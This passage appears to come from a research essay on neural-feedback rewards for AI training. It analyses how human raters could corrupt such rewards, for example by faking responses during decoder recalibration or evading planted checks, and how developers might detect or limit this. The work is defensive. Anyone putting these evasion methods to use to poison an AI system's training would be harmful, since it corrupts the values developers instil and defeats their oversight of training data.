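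Planted failures should expose a lazy rater quickly. If a rater ignores half of them, the share flagged falls from 0.8 to about 0.5. Around 17 planted failures are enough to detect the drop if the developer knows the decoder's normal accuracy for that person. A rater who reverses every response would be detected even sooner.

Targeted distortion is much harder to catch this way. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of planted questions should equal the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. A rater who makes 10,000 judgements would see 100 planted questions. Spread evenly over 20 behaviours, they would give five for each, far fewer than the 96 calculated above.

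Raters may also learn to recognise the planted items. The same article warns that workers notice and flag questions from a small pool when they recur. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) says that people can easily tell simple attention checks from the real task, pass them, and still do the real task badly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes planting preference questions with highly certain answers, and notes that raters can defeat planted questions by colluding. Even without collusion, such questions are unlikely to catch a rater with an agenda, who can answer them honestly and lie only on questions where people disagree.

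A developer can ask raters for their opinion after some of the trials and compare it with the decoded response. A mismatch could expose a rater who fakes only one of them. The comparison misses a rater who fakes both to match, which is easy for someone who keeps a false goal in mind. It may also miss covert training, because the neurofeedback experiment on faces changed people's stated preferences too.

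Disagreement between the decoder and a rater's stated answer is hard to interpret. A decoder that is right 80% of the time will disagree with an honest rater on one trial in five. Developers who want brain data because stated answers may be flattering or dishonest also cannot assume that the stated answer is the true one when the two conflict.

*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes online workers who labelled political posts without reading them, even though the researchers had hired only people with approval rates of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. The researchers had eight people label each post, calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other seven, and discarded the work of anyone who agreed less than a quarter of the time.

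Agreement between raters is a weaker check on brain responses because the decoder adds its own mistakes. If each decoder is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two honest raters who share an opinion will produce matching flags only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An honest rater with an unusual opinion could also fail the check, while a rater who distorts responses to only one behaviour could pass it, because they will agree with the others on nearly everything.

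The damage a dishonest rater can do also depends on how the developer combines the raters' preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with an existing training method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the rater strongly disagrees with the others and gains influence by pretending to care a great deal about something that no rater actually cares about. To counter this, they estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median. If four raters give some feature of an answer the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 and a fifth claims 10, the mean is 2.16 but the median is still 0.2.

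They also proved that any method under which nobody ever gains by lying must, in the worst case, do at least k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of raters. Their median method avoids this limit by making extra assumptions and tolerating a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each rater supplies more data. These are mathematical results about stated preferences, and nobody has tested them on people wearing electrodes. A median also gives no protection if most of the raters collude, or if they all use the same display and it trains them in the same direction.

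*Periodic recalibration.* Brain signals drift even in honest people, so developers need to check their decoders and sometimes retrain them. Kim and colleagues kept theirs fixed during training but allowed for occasional updates. Retraining can hide the fact that a rater's responses have faded, because the new decoder may treat the faded responses as normal. Testing the old decoder on known errors before retraining it can reveal the change.

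A dishonest rater can also exploit recalibration by responding falsely during it, which trains the decoder on the wrong pattern, and then responding naturally for the rest of the day. A decoder trained only on other people's data, like Kim's, avoids this risk but may be less accurate for the person wearing the electrodes. A change in a rater's responses does not prove that anything is wrong. Research on feedback by button, which Poole and Lee summarise, found that people praise a good action less once a program performs it reliably.

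Developers can also limit the damage by giving the neural reward a smaller weight. With the weight of 0.3 that worked best in the follow-up by Kim and colleagues, no response could change the reward by more than 0.15 at any step. But a small weight offers little protection against a rater who targets one of two behaviours with the same task reward, because even a small neural reward can give one a higher total than the other.

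Sensors for muscles, eyes and breathing can catch some of the cruder methods, and unusually slow answers may expose a rater who is following a secret rule. Neither would reveal a rater who has adopted a different goal.

### Compared with pressing a button

A rater can lie more easily with a button than with a brain response. Pressing the wrong button takes no skill, works on every trial and can completely reverse a judgement. For most raters, a neural reward would therefore be harder to game than a button rating, except where they can adopt a false goal.

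A neural reward would also be harder to police than a button press. Suppose a button records the rater's intended answer correctly 98% of the time. If the rater falsely rejects one of two equally good behaviours on 30% of trials, its rejection rate rises from 0.02 to about 0.31, and the developer needs only about 22 trials per behaviour to notice, compared with 96 for the brain signal. Each lie distorts the reward more with a button, but the decoder's errors make lies harder to detect. A rater with odd brain responses can blame the decoder, often correctly, but repeatedly pressing the wrong button is harder to explain.

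The larger difference is for honest raters, who generally know which answer they gave when they press a button and can object if the record is wrong. A rater whose error responses have faded after months of bonuses may not have noticed the change, and has no way to correct the record.
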